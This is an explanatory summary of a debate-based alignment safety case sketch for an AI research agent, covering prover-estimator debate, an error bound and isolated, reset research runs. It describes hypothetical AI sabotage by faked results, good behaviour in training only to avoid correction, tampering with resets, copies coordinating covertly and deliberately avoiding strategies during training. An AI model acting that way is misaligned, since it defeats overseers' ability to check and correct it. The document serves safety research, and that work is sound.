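Audits find errors after a system has made them, but a developer might want to argue in advance that a whole deployment will be honest enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The system in this one is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers and sets out four claims that the developer has to defend.

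1. Training has taught the system to play a debating game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction *r* of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising past a slightly higher limit during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks its answer into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a claim to dispute, and the two debate it in the same way. A model that imitates human judges decides the last claim. The design is meant to stop a prover from winning with an argument whose flaw neither player can find. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument even when small changes in the probabilities would change the result,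 although the method may be less useful in that case.

After release, the two players still debate every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the system. This should preserve the incentive to be honest when the tasks change, and counter a system that behaved well in training only to avoid being corrected.

Let *L* be the most damage one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between retrainings and *T* the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss would grow no faster than in proportion to

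> L × k × √T + L × r × T

The first term covers the time it takes to correct the system, and it adds less to the average loss per decision as *T* grows. The second covers mistakes that the debates never catch, and it grows with every decision. An error rate of 1% means 10,000 errors in a million decisions. The company can probably tolerate them if each wastes at most an hour of a researcher's time. But if a single error could release a dangerous program, 1% would be far too high, and retraining would come too late.

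Buhl and colleagues therefore choose a setting in which a single error does little harm. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and has to show that one run contains too few errors for sabotage to succeed.

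Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes 50 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the system averages ten errors per run, and if the errors are independent, it will practically never make 50. But an average of 1% over a hundred runs could also come from 1,000 errors in one run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument works only if the runs are isolated from one another. They warn that the system might interfere with the resets, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

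They also accept that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims could miss claims that are true but misleading, and that other methods may be needed for errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful". One idea they are working on, "unexploitable search", would prevent a system from using its choice among equally good answers to serve a hidden aim. The adviser who chooses between two reports by tossing a coin is a simple example.

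Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. For example, nobody knows how to rule out that a system deliberately avoided certain good strategies during training to keep the training from reinforcing them.

A public chatbot would be a harder case. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, which covers much of politics. It also relies on correcting the system before many errors accumulate. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a day and is retrained weekly has seven billion between corrections. In the referendum, each conversation could change at most one vote, but ten million conversations were enough to change the result before the company could retrain the model.
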